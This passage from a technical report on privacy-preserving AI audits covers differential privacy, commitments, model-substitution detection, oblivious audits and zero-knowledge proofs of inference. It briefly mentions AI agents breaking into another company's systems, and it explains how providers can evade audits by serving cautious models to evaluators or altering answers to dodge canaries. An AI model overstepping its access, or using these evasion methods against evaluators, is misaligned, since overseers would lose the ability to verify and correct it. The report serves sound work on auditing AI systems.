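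So the developer's risk depends more on what the replies contain than on how many there are. Distillers especially want written-out reasoning. Infobae reports that Alibaba's operators added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude show its reasoning before answering. A competitor would gain much more from a test of advanced programming that shows the evaluator the model's full reasoning than from a test of harmful prompts, which the model mostly answers with short refusals. A developer could reasonably ask for tighter limits on the programming test.

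Defences against distillation can also interfere with audits. Anthropic lists high volume in a few areas and highly repetitive prompts as signs of an attack, but safety tests also fit that description. It has been working on safeguards that make replies less useful as training material. *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates, on early evidence, that these reduce harvested data by around 90 to 99%. If such a safeguard mistook an evaluator for a distiller and altered the replies, the evaluator would be measuring the safeguard and might never find out. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced a statement in which Anthropic apologised for putting invisible safeguards into its Fable 5 model, calling them "the wrong tradeoff". Willison reports that flagged requests now visibly go to an older model instead. Evaluators need at least that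 much notice when a safeguard affects their tests.

### Limiting what comes out

A developer can cap the number of prompts, which directly limits both the bits and the training material that leave the system but makes the result less certain. Suppose the test prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests a model might meet, and the model's true failure rate is 4%. The chance of measuring a failure rate under 2% is less than one in a thousand with 1,000 prompts, but 9% with 100. The effect of a cap also depends on the type of audit. Goyal and colleagues found that the number of queries mattered a lot for estimating how differently a model treats two groups, but only modestly for detecting lies, where some view of the model's internals mattered more.

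Query budgets are also hard to enforce against people who cooperate. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that once someone had done the expensive preparatory work on a model, reconstructing another score list would take about 800 API calls instead of 20,000 or more. That person could publish the preparatory work for others to use. Carlini and colleagues add that a provider would have to pool records of all its customers' queries to catch one person with many accounts, which creates another privacy problem. They also noticed that if a provider sets the limit just below the number of queries that would reveal a model's width, anyone who discovers the limit learns the width. An audit under contract avoids some of these problems because the developer knows who the evaluator is, but evaluators may still share what they learn with each other.

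Releasing only aggregates, such as the total number of harmful replies, removes nearly all the training material, but it also prevents the evaluator from seeing what went wrong. For example, 17 rude jokes and 17 sets of instructions for making a nerve agent give the same count. Separate totals for each type of harm would give the evaluator some idea of what went wrong, though they would reveal a few more bits. The evaluator also has to trust the program that sorts the replies. Wrongly flagging 1% of harmless replies would add about ten to a true count of 17 and turn a pass into a fail. The evaluator can reduce this problem by first checking the program on a public model whose replies it can read, although the program may make different mistakes on the hidden model.

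An evaluator can also learn the result for a single prompt by comparing two aggregates. Suppose 17 of 1,000 prompts draw harmful replies, and a second run that omits one prompt gives 16 of 999. If the model replies the same way each time, the omitted prompt drew a harmful reply. An evaluator with unlimited runs can recover the result for every prompt this way, so the developer needs to limit the number of aggregate results as well as the number of prompts.

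Rounding makes each result less informative. Rounding the count to the nearest ten leaves 101 possible values, or 6.7 bits, but any count from 15 to 24 would appear as 20, and nobody could tell whether the developer's claim was true. A better option is to compare the exact count with the threshold inside the protected system and release only "pass" or "fail". This works for a single test, but with repeated tests the evaluator could swap harmless prompts, one at a time, for prompts that it already knew would draw harmful replies. If the result changed to a fail after the third swap, the original count was 17. Carlini and colleagues used the same idea on language models that gave no scores. They raised a token's score until the model chose that token, and the size of the increase revealed the original score.

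A person can also review the results before release and remove anything sensitive. Reviewers can recognise a leaked system prompt or a description of a safeguard that no numerical limit would have stopped. But they can also remove embarrassing findings by calling them confidential. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI let outside researchers investigate but kept the right to remove any non-public information from their report, as Goyal and colleagues recount. Readers of such a report can't judge what is missing. To limit the reviewer's discretion, the parties could agree in advance on the form of the result and a short list of what may be removed, and choose a reviewer whom the developer does not employ. Some findings, such as a working method for defeating a safeguard, would still need to stay secret for a while.

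### Noise and differential privacy

The remaining defence is to add random noise to the results. Enough noise on every token score would stop the 2024 attacks, but Carlini and colleagues warn that it could make the model less useful. Noise on the final count does less harm, and differential privacy gives a way to decide how much to add.

Let *M* be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a partly random result. It satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

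Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

In other words, changing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. If ε is 0.1, that factor is about 1.1, and someone who sees the result can hardly tell whether a particular record was in the data. If ε is 1, the factor is about 2.7. The guarantee holds whatever else the recipient knows, whereas redacting names from a database provides no such guarantee.

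The usual method for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked curve, with a scale of 1/ε. If each of the evaluator's prompts is a record, changing one alters the count by at most one, so a little noise is enough to hide the change. With ε at 1, a true count of 17 would come out as 20 or more about once in 40 audits. With ε at 0.1, this would happen more than a third of the time, and the test would be nearly useless for checking the 2% claim. If the aim is only to estimate the model's general failure rate, the noise at ε = 1 adds very little error. For a model that fails 2% of the time, the count from a random sample of 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of 4.4 without the noise and 4.6 with it.

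Repetition weakens the protection. If the system draws fresh noise each time, the average of 100 runs has only a tenth of the noise. Differential privacy accounts for this by adding up the values of ε, so two results with an ε of 1 each have a combined ε of at most 2. Noisy results therefore still need a budget, which the parties can set by agreeing on a total ε and stopping when they reach it.

Differential privacy is well suited to protecting people's records. If a developer used it when training a model on medical notes, no later audit of the model could reveal much about any one patient's note, whatever prompts the evaluator chose. It could also help hide an individual test prompt from a developer who saw only the published count.

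Differential privacy is designed to hide one record among many, so it is a bad fit for the model's own secrets. To protect the model in the same way, *D* and *D′* would have to be two different models. One might give no harmful replies and the other 1,000, so the noise would need a scale of 1,000/ε, which would swamp a count that can never exceed 1,000. The definition would require a safe model and a dangerous one to produce nearly the same distribution of results, when the purpose of the audit is to tell them apart. A developer could ask for something narrower, such as noise that hides the model's width but not its failure rate. There is no general formula for this, so it would need a separate analysis of how that secret affects each result.

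### Summaries of other people's conversations

Some of the secrets in an audit belong to the model's users rather than to the developer or the auditor. Finding out how people misuse a model in practice requires examining their conversations, which may include medical worries, business plans and names. Clio, a system Anthropic built for this purpose, is an example of output privacy applied to text results.

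*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that shows analysts a map of conversation topics, such as help with tax forms, so that they do not need to read the conversations. A language model writes a short summary of each conversation, under instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details. The system discards groups that contain too few people or conversations. Finally, a model checks the remaining descriptions and removes any that could still identify someone.

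Grouping similar conversations can reveal misuse that nobody would spot in a single one. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. Each request looked harmless, but the accounts used similar prompts, so the pattern stood out once Clio had grouped the conversations.

Clio protects privacy through a series of filters, without a value of ε. Noise is much harder to add to a sentence than to a number. A description could also reveal a secret without naming anyone. An analyst in the airline industry would learn a great deal from "planning a merger between two regional airlines", even if dozens of employees had contributed to the group. The minimum group size also limits safety monitoring, because one person planning an attack alone would fall below it. A developer therefore still needs tools that flag individual conversations, and those tools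 expose more information.

The filters also protect users only from the people who read the summaries. Anthropic's systems process every conversation in readable form, so Clio provides output privacy but no input privacy against Anthropic. An outside evaluator could receive the summaries without learning who the users were, but could not tell whether Anthropic had left out the most troubling conversations before the analysis began.

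## Input verification: showing that the right model and data were tested

Input verification is the assurance that inputs are what they are said to be. As Trask and colleagues define it, recipients can check that information came from a source they trust, and senders can show that it came from them. They add that newer methods can confirm a single attribute, such as the date range a record falls in, without revealing the rest of the record.

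In the audit of the 2% claim, the evaluator needs to know whether the tested weights are from the model the developer named, and whether customers get that same model. If the developer also supplies data, such as logs of past conversations, the evaluator needs to know whether the data is genuine and complete. The developer needs the same assurance about the evaluator's hidden prompts.

### Committing to a file

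The basic tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits. Changing a single weight in a model file produces a very different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string.

To commit to its model, the developer first writes the weights to a file in a fixed order and format, because otherwise two copies of the same model could give different hashes. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses commitments in a scheme for pricing training data, also rounds each weight to eight decimal places. The developer then picks a long random number *r*, attaches it to the file *m*, and publishes

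*c* = Hash(*m* ‖ *r*)

where ‖ means joining end to end. When the audit begins, someone with permission to read *m* and *r*, or a program inside an enclave, recomputes the hash. If the result equals *c*, this is the file the developer committed to.

Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) write in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a commitment must be binding, so that nobody can open it to two different files, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file. The hash function makes it binding and the random number makes it hiding.

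The random number is needed because many secrets in an audit are easy to guess, even though nobody could guess eight billion weights. If the evaluator committed to a count of harmful replies by hashing the number alone, anyone could hash every number from 0 to 1,000 and see which one matched. And if the developer's "new" model were a public model under another name, anyone could find that out by hashing the public models. The random number prevents both, which means it also hides the reuse of a public model, something outsiders might want to know about.

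With a single hash, nobody can check part of a file without seeing all of it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. Suppose the evaluator has four prompts, A, B, C and D. It hashes each prompt, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together. Finally, it hashes those two combined hashes together to get the root, which it publishes. If the developer later disputes whether C was in the test, the evaluator reveals C, the hash of D, and the combined hash of A and B. The developer can compute the root from these and compare it with the published one, without seeing the other prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the evaluator would reveal one prompt and ten hashes. Each prompt must be hashed with its own random number, or the developer could guess D and check the guess against its hash.

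Hash trees work for models too. *TAO* (2025) hashes each block of weights separately, so a challenger can check one block on its own. *OVIG* (2026), a system for checking outsourced training, publishes only the roots for the starting model and the training data. It hashes each item along with its position, so nobody can rearrange the items afterwards.

### What a matching hash leaves open

A matching hash shows that the file has not changed since the developer published the commitment. It doesn't show where the file came from, how the developer trained it or whether anyone uses it. The developer who tested a specially cautious model could have committed to that model months in advance, and every hash would have matched. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap in its protocol for checking a model's computations, which assumes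 that the commitment to the weights is correct.

A digital signature shows who made the commitment. The developer signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the developer signs the statement "this is the model we sell as version 4", the signature doesn't prove that the statement is true, but the developer cannot later deny having made it.

A developer could also publish several commitments and later open whichever one suited it. The evaluator should therefore accept only one commitment per audit. The developer should make that commitment before learning anything about the test, because it could otherwise train a model to pass it, as Luck and colleagues demonstrate.

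Harmless changes to a model also change its hash. Companies often serve a compressed copy with less precise weights, which has a completely different hash from the original. Comparing the two hashes doesn't show whether the developer retrained the model or only rounded its weights. The weights are only part of the product, too. Anthropic, for example, sends some flagged requests to an older model, so one product name can cover two sets of weights. A useful commitment would have to include the system prompt, the filters and the rules for choosing between models.

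### Model substitution

Bucknall and colleagues point out that the version of a model that sells best may not be the one that does best in an audit. This gives a developer a reason for model substitution, which means submitting one version for testing and selling another. When the evaluator tests through an API, the developer only has to recognise the evaluator's account and send its prompts to the more cautious version.

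Most research on substitution concerns providers that quietly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises well-known test questions, answers them with the genuine model, and answers everything else with the cheaper one. In a safety audit, the equivalent would be to answer the test questions with a more cautious model than the one users get.

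Substituting one model for another is hard to detect from the replies alone. Cai and colleagues found that asking models to identify themselves worked much less well after a hidden instruction told them they were Meta's LLaMA. The classifiers they trained to distinguish a model from its compressed copy did about as well as chance. Even with the randomness in word choice turned off, replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the models, so a mismatch doesn't prove substitution.

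Newer statistical tests do better. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, measures how surprising each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers configure the model differently, which shifts all the replies together, so the method corrects for that shift and counts the replies that still look out of place. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in API fees, its detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of 16 test settings when a provider swapped models on one request in ten. The false alarm rate stayed below 7% for all 26 honest services.

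The test never caught a one-in-ten swap when the substitute was the previous release of the same model, served from its developer's own platform with ordinary user settings. It caught the same substitute 69% of the time when another company served it. The failure is worrying for audits because a cautious variant of the developer's current model would probably be at least as hard to detect. The test also requires the advertised model's weights, so outsiders can use it only on open models. For a closed model, the evaluator would have to run the test inside an enclave that held the committed weights.

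### Linking the audited model to the deployed one

Bluemke and colleagues propose a trusted registry of models, audits and findings. Someone building an educational app could use it to check that a particular model version is approved for use with children. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identifier, which would reveal nothing about the model's design. A developer could attach an old identifier to a new model, so the registry should also store a commitment. Customers then need a way to connect the registry entry to the replies they receive.

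Secure hardware can provide this connection. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* describes a system in which the enclave hashes the weights once at startup and signs the hash together with a one-time number, which prevents anyone from passing off an old report as a new one. The customer compares the signed hash with the registry. Cai and colleagues measured a loss of only 3–15% in output speed on an H100. They think the main obstacle is adoption, because the provider has to install the hardware and agree to issue the reports.

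A developer could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof to each reply, showing that the committed model produced it. The next section explains these proofs, which take too much computation to use on every reply. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes spot checks, in which the evaluator sends prompts that look like an ordinary customer's and asks for proof only after the replies arrive. In the paper's example, the provider cheats on a tenth of requests and each check has only a 1% chance of exposing a dishonest reply, but about 3,000 checks would catch the provider with 95% probability. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the number of customers, and the prototype slowed the service by only about 1%.

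The calculation assumes that the provider swaps models to save money, which is worthwhile only if it does so often. A developer that passed its audit with a cautious model might use a less cautious one only for the few requests that the first would refuse. If these made up one request in 1,000, the evaluator would need about 300,000 checks. It would need far fewer if it focused on requests that a cautious model would probably refuse, as long as the developer couldn't tell that they came from the evaluator.

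### Hiding which answers count

These links depend on the developer installing special hardware or producing proofs about its model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) require less of the developer in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*. They assume that a regulator can impose an audit procedure, and that the developer may change any of its answers without changing its product.

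The motivating case is a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches therefore gave them too favourable a picture of the site.

Godinot and colleagues analyze a fairness audit in which a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people in two groups. The gap *d* is the difference between the two groups' rates of yes decisions, and the model passes if the gap is no larger than a tolerance ε. If the smaller group in the audit has *s* members, changing one answer narrows the gap by at most 1/*s*, so a developer who knows the audit set must change at least (*d* − ε) × *s* answers to pass. If the audit set has 200 people in each group and the gap exceeds the tolerance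 by 0.01, the developer has to change only two answers.

The evaluator can try to catch this with canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows, perhaps because it has asked them through the public service. Suppose the developer changes *m* of *n* answers, and each of *k* canaries has a probability *q* of escaping recognition. The chance that at least one of them exposes a change is

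1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)ᵏ

For two changes in 400, with five canaries and *q* at 0.8, that is only 2%.

The R²esPIR protocol hides the audit set inside a larger set of queries that the developer and evaluator agree on in advance. The developer answers every query and commits to the answers. The evaluator then picks a random subset and fetches only those answers, without the developer learning which ones. The developer therefore can't tailor its answers to the audit set, and the evaluator learns no more about the model than in an ordinary audit of the same size.

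The fetching step is called private information retrieval, and it applies homomorphic encryption to the finished answers instead of the model. Suppose the stored answers are 3, 8 and 5, and the evaluator wants the second. The evaluator encrypts each entry of the list 0, 1, 0 and sends the encrypted list to the developer. The developer multiplies each encrypted entry by the matching answer and adds the results, which gives an encrypted 0 × 3 + 1 × 8 + 0 × 5 = 8. Only the evaluator can decrypt this, and the developer can't tell which answer the evaluator requested.

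Because the evaluator chooses at random, the gap in its subset will be close to the gap in the whole candidate set, but not identical. A developer who wants to pass with probability at least 1 − δ can therefore do so by changing

(*d* − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / *s*)) × *S*

answers, where *d* is now the gap in the candidate set and *S* is the size of its smaller group. The square root is a margin against an unlucky draw.

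Godinot and colleagues simulated this with records of credit-card defaults, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and a set of tweets called HateDay. They used decision-tree models, not language models. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set, and the developer had to hide half its gap. The table gives their results for 50 canaries.

| Data and groups | Answers changed, known set | Answers changed, hidden set | Chance of detection, known set | Chance of detection, hidden set |
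|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit cards, age | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
| Credit cards, education | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit cards, marriage | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 7 | 26 | 2% | 3% |

Detection became almost twice as likely in most settings, but it stayed very unlikely for HateDay, where the gap was tiny and the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidates.

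These figures probably overstate the benefit. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough to pass, but a developer might need fewer. When the margin for bad luck is larger than ε, no number of changes can satisfy the formula, so Godinot and colleagues counted the changes needed to remove the gap completely. They say this happened in some settings, but their published figures imply that it happened in all seven. The simulated developer therefore hid half its gap from the ordinary audit and all of it from the other audit, and that difference alone doubles the share of changed answers. For COMPAS and race, a standard estimate of sampling error suggests that about 94 changes would give the developer an 80% chance of passing. The canaries would then catch it about 75% of the time, only slightly more often than in the ordinary audit.

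Enlarging the candidate set doesn't make detection more likely either. Doubling the number of candidates means the developer must make twice as many changes, but each canary is no more likely to be among them. Hiding the audit set helps mainly because the developer can no longer be sure of passing with the fewest possible changes.

The protocol takes little time to run. Excluding preparation, fetching one answer took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte database and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte one, so fetching 1,000 answers from the larger database would take about an hour. The developer also has to run its model on every candidate.

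R²esPIR is a poor fit for the 2% claim because the developer sees all the candidates. The developer wouldn't know which 1,000 of the 10,000 prompts counted, but it could train on all of them or answer them all with its cautious model. Godinot and colleagues accept that running a committed model on encrypted queries would be stronger, but consider it impractical for now.

Canaries could still help, especially if the evaluator chose prompts that had drawn harmful replies through an ordinary customer account. If the real model always failed on these and the cautious one failed on half of them, five canaries would expose the swap 97% of the time. Real models vary from run to run, so the evaluator would need more than five. Goyal and colleagues tested another way to spot manipulated answers, which a later section describes.

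### What the developer leaves out

An evaluator can check the files it receives, but it can't tell from them whether there are others. Suppose the developer supplies a year of conversation logs. If the developer published a hash of each day's log at the time, the evaluator can confirm that nobody has edited the logs since. If the entries are numbered, it can also check whether any have been removed. But a conversation that the developer never logged would leave no gap in the numbering.

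Researchers who study social media have often received faulty or incomplete data. Godinot and colleagues cite errors in Facebook data that undermined published academic work, and studies in which TikTok's research interface did not reflect what users saw. Commitments would not have prevented either problem. Facebook could have committed to its faulty dataset, and the hashes would have matched.

Selective disclosure is harder to detect than forgery. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026) considers a developer who trains many models and discloses only the one that suits its purposes. An auditor who reran the disclosed code on the disclosed data would find nothing wrong, because the manipulation lay in choosing which model to disclose. The paper suggests pre-registration, in which the developer records in advance how it will search for a model, and auditors later check that the disclosed model came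 from that plan. A developer could still run an unregistered search before registering its plan. States can conceal activity in a similar way, as the section on agreements between rivals discusses.

Evaluators can better verify the data a developer gives them if they can compare it with records the developer doesn't control. For example, an evaluator could talk to the model through ordinary accounts and later look for those conversations in the logs. If the developer had left out 5% of all conversations at random, an evaluator who had planted 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. To catch a developer that left out only the most troubling conversations, the planted ones would have to look just as troubling. Evaluators could also check whether the total usage on customers' bills matches the logs.

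The law can also make omissions riskier. *Adversarial Multiplicity* notes that fabricating information may bring severe penalties, while a developer can vaguely describe selective disclosure as "model search". A regulator could require the developer to sign a statement that it has declared every model it trained for the product. The statement wouldn't prove that there were no other models, but if an employee or a leaked file revealed one, the developer could no longer excuse the omission as model search.

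## Output verification: proving that a benchmark result was computed correctly

Output verification is the assurance that the agreed computation ran correctly on the agreed inputs. Commitments can fix the developer's weights and the evaluator's 1,000 prompts, but they wouldn't stop the developer from counting 31 harmful replies and reporting 14.

An evaluator without access to the model's weights can't rerun a benchmark to check the result, but can ask for a zero-knowledge proof, which relies on mathematics, or a remote attestation, which requires trusting the chip's maker.

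### A proof of the 2% claim

To prove the 2% claim in zero knowledge, both sides first commit to their files. The weights stay hidden from the evaluator, but the evaluator has to show the developer the prompts, because only someone who runs the model can make the proof. A double-blind evaluation would require running the proving software inside an enclave. Otherwise, the evaluator has to retire the prompts afterwards. The developer still can't tune its model to the prompts for this audit, because it committed to its weights before seeing them.

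Next, the parties turn the test into equations. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, write the whole computation as

*C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*

where *C* consists only of additions and multiplications of whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime. The public input *x* contains the two commitments, and *y* is the published result. The witness *w* is everything that stays hidden from the public, including the weights, the prompts and every intermediate value.

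Suppose the model were a single artificial neuron with hidden weights *w*₁ = 2 and *w*₂ = 5, which receives the numbers 4 and 1. The equations are *a* = *w*₁ × 4, *b* = *w*₂ × 1 and *s* = *a* + *b*. A correct run gives *a* = 8, *b* = 5 and *s* = 13. If the developer claimed that *s* was 12, the third equation would fail. Further equations tie the weights to the commitment and apply the scoring rule to each reply. If a second model judges the replies, the equations must also cover its arithmetic.

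The developer then runs the model, records every value and produces a proof that the values satisfy all the equations. Anyone can check this proof against the two commitments. The public learns only that the committed model gave, say, 17 harmful replies on the committed test.

Such a proof needs three properties. Completeness means an honest developer with a true result can always produce a proof that passes. Soundness means a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of making a false result pass. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) puts that chance at 2⁻¹⁰³ for the interactive form of its proof system. Zero knowledge means the checker learns nothing from the proof except that the result is true. Cryptographers establish this by showing that someone without the secrets could have simulated everything the checker sees.

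### Why checking can cost less than computing

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that it takes much less work to check such a product than to compute it. Suppose the developer claims that

| *A* | *B* | *C* = *A* × *B* |
|---|---|---|
| 1  2 | 5  6 | 19  22 |
| 3  4 | 7  8 | 43  50 |

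The checker picks two random whole numbers from 0 to 100, say 2 and 3, and treats them as a column, *r*. Multiplying *B* by *r* gives 28 and 38, and multiplying *A* by that result gives 104 and 236. Multiplying *C* by *r* also gives 104 and 236, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in *C*, the last number would have been 239, and the check would have failed. The check would miss this error only if the second random number were 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance. Choosing from a larger range can make that chance as small as the checker likes.

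For two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications. The check takes about 50 million because it only multiplies a matrix by a column.

The developer must fix *C* before learning *r*. If it knew the checker would use 2 and 3, it could change the bottom row from 43 and 50 to 46 and 48, which also gives 236. Many systems avoid a live exchange by computing the random numbers from a hash of the developer's committed values, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic. The developer can't choose the hash, but it can try again with slightly different values, so the chance of passing by luck has to be extremely small.

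In Freivalds' test, the checker sees all three matrices, but an evaluator may not have access to them. Modern proof systems apply the same idea to matrices the prover has committed to. Sable, for example, uses the sumcheck protocol, in which random challenges reduce a claim about a huge sum to a claim about a few values that the prover can open.

### Rounding and other awkward steps

Some steps in a model are hard to express as additions and multiplications. A common one replaces every negative number with zero. Provers handle such steps with a table that lists each permitted input beside its output, and prove that every pair they used appears in the table. Sable's table has about 67 million (2²⁶) rows, and a 16,384-token run requires about 700 billion lookups. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proofs about training, Softmax, another such step, took 56–64% of the proving time on four models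 with between one and two billion weights.

Rounding causes trouble because the equations use whole numbers. A prover might store 0.37 and 0.25 as 37 and 25, in hundredths. It multiplies them to get 925, then divides by 100 and rounds down to 9. The natural equation is 925 = 100 × 9 + 25, but 925 = 100 × 5 + 425 is also true and would let a dishonest developer claim 5. So the proof also has to show that the remainder lies between 0 and 99.

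Wrapping can also let a model pass a test it should fail. If the arithmetic wrapped at 101, a count of 108 harmful replies would become 7 and pass. Real systems use much larger primes, but they also compute with larger numbers. Solberg notes that one step of a transformer, the usual design for language models, can produce sums near 2³⁰ when the prime is only about 2³¹, so he gives a bound for every step to rule out wrapping.

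Ordinary models also use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A busy server may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so the same prompt can produce different replies.

Most proof systems therefore prove a whole-number copy of the model. Solberg proved a copy of Qwen2.5-32B that chose the same most likely token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. The mismatch is more obvious over whole replies. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model in Anthropic's system FlashProve, and none matched that model's top choice at every token.

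Average scores change less than individual replies. On two other models, Solberg's copies stayed within 1.6 points of the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. That would be acceptable for many purposes, but as with the rounding in MPC, even a small shift could change the outcome of a 2% claim. Ideally, the developer would sell the whole-number version, so that the proof covered the actual product.

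### From visa lotteries to a 400-billion-weight model

The idea of proving that a hidden program followed its rules predates today's language models. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argued in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to hold an automated decision to account. In one of their examples, the American visa lottery, an agency could commit to its procedure in advance and later give applicants a proof that their results followed from it. They called the goal procedural regularity, meaning that the same announced rules apply to everyone.

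South and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to benchmark scores in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. They bundled proofs of a private model's answers into a certificate of its overall score. The test data was public, so a developer could have trained on it. Their software, ezkl, was practical only for small models. *ZKTorch* (2025) reports that ezkl needed 966 seconds for a language model with a million weights.

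Also in 2024, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues introduced ZKAudit, which covers training too. The developer proves that a hidden model was trained on data it had cryptographically committed to, and can then answer questions such as whether the data contained a copyrighted work. Scaramuzza and colleagues report that ZKAudit supports a recommendation model and MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million weights.

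Proofs for language models then advanced quickly. *ZKTorch* generated a proof for GPT-2, which has 117 million weights, in 599 seconds and checked it in 12. On the same machine, an earlier system, ZKML, took 3,601 seconds to generate a proof and 19 to check it. *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, introduced a system designed specifically for language models. Solberg says it generates a proof for GPT-2 in about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that zkLLM, a 2024 system that uses a graphics processor, took 803 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights.

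Three further systems appeared in November 2026. Anthropic released FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Solberg of MoonMath.ai published Sable, and Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next. The table also includes zkLLM's results on a 7-billion-weight model, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The systems ran on different hardware and prove different things, so the times are not a ranking.

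| System | Model and number of weights | Proving time | Proof size | Checking time | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 7 billion | 388 s | 183 kB | 2.4 s | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.6 billion | 450 s, for a sample of the steps | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s | By design, but the security proof is incomplete |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | 19 s | No |
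| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 18.8 MB | 17 s | Yes |

Llama 4 Maverick seems to be the largest model for which anyone has both proved that an output was computed correctly and published the resources required. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a provable version of DeepSeek, whose best-known models are larger, so which model is the largest depends on how much of such a model counts as proved. Maverick's total size also overstates the computation involved, because it is a mixture of experts and uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only one token of a reply. An optional setting covers every token, but checks them against a looser rule than requiring each to be the model's top choice.

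Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives FlashProve's speed as about 110 tokens per second on one H100. If each prompt and its reply in the worked example fit into 1,024 tokens, proving all 1,000 pairs would take about 2.6 hours, after 39 minutes of preparation. The proofs would fill 19 GB, and checking them one after another on a 24-thread processor would take nearly five hours. Proving the scoring program would add to these totals. Running the same test with cryptographic input privacy would take months or years, so proofs are now much closer to practical use in audits.

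Full proofs still require too much computation to accompany every reply to a customer. FlashProve needs 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as ordinary software to process the same text. Scaramuzza and colleagues conclude that full proofs make most sense for on-demand audits, where a regulator asks for evidence about a limited number of answers.

Sable would suit audits that need to cover a whole reply, including the random choice of words and the point at which the model stops. FlashProve doesn't check random choices, and a developer could cut a harmful reply short and still pass its check. But Sable's proofs reveal some information about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs, or 20 audits of 1,000 prompts each, would reveal a closed model's weights. He recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

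Mathematical security doesn't guarantee that the software is correct. Anthropic's collaborators used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to verify FlashProve's protocol, but Help Net Security reports that Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Some older systems, including ezkl, also depend on a setup ceremony that generates secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs.

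### Proving only a sample

The developer can save most of the cost by proving only some of the answers. It first commits to all 1,000 replies and their scores. The evaluator then picks 100 at random, and the developer has to prove those. If 30 of the 1,000 answers are false, the chance that at least one is among the 100 is

1 − (970 × 969 × … × 871) / (1,000 × 999 × … × 901) ≈ 96%

The developer must commit to its answers before it learns which 100 will be checked, or it could answer those honestly and falsify the rest. Letting the developer derive the sample from a hash is risky here because it can keep trying until it gets a sample that suits it. Song says this takes 12.5 milliseconds in one system that proves a few sampled parts of a 70-billion-weight model. A live evaluator avoids the problem by choosing the sample itself.

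Sampling works badly when the result is close to the threshold. A developer with 24 harmful replies needs to falsify only five to report 19, and 100 proofs would catch it 41% of the time. Raising that to 95% would take about 450 proofs. With 20 harmful replies, one false answer is enough, and the chance of exposing it is the share of answers proved. The evaluator could ask for full proof only when the reported count falls just below 20. To avoid that, a dishonest developer would have to report a lower count by falsifying more answers, which makes the sample more likely to catch it.

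Sampling can also take place within a single reply. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method in which the developer commits to every value in the run and then opens a randomly chosen path through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took 12.44 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to generate a proof. But opening the path reveals some of the model's weights.

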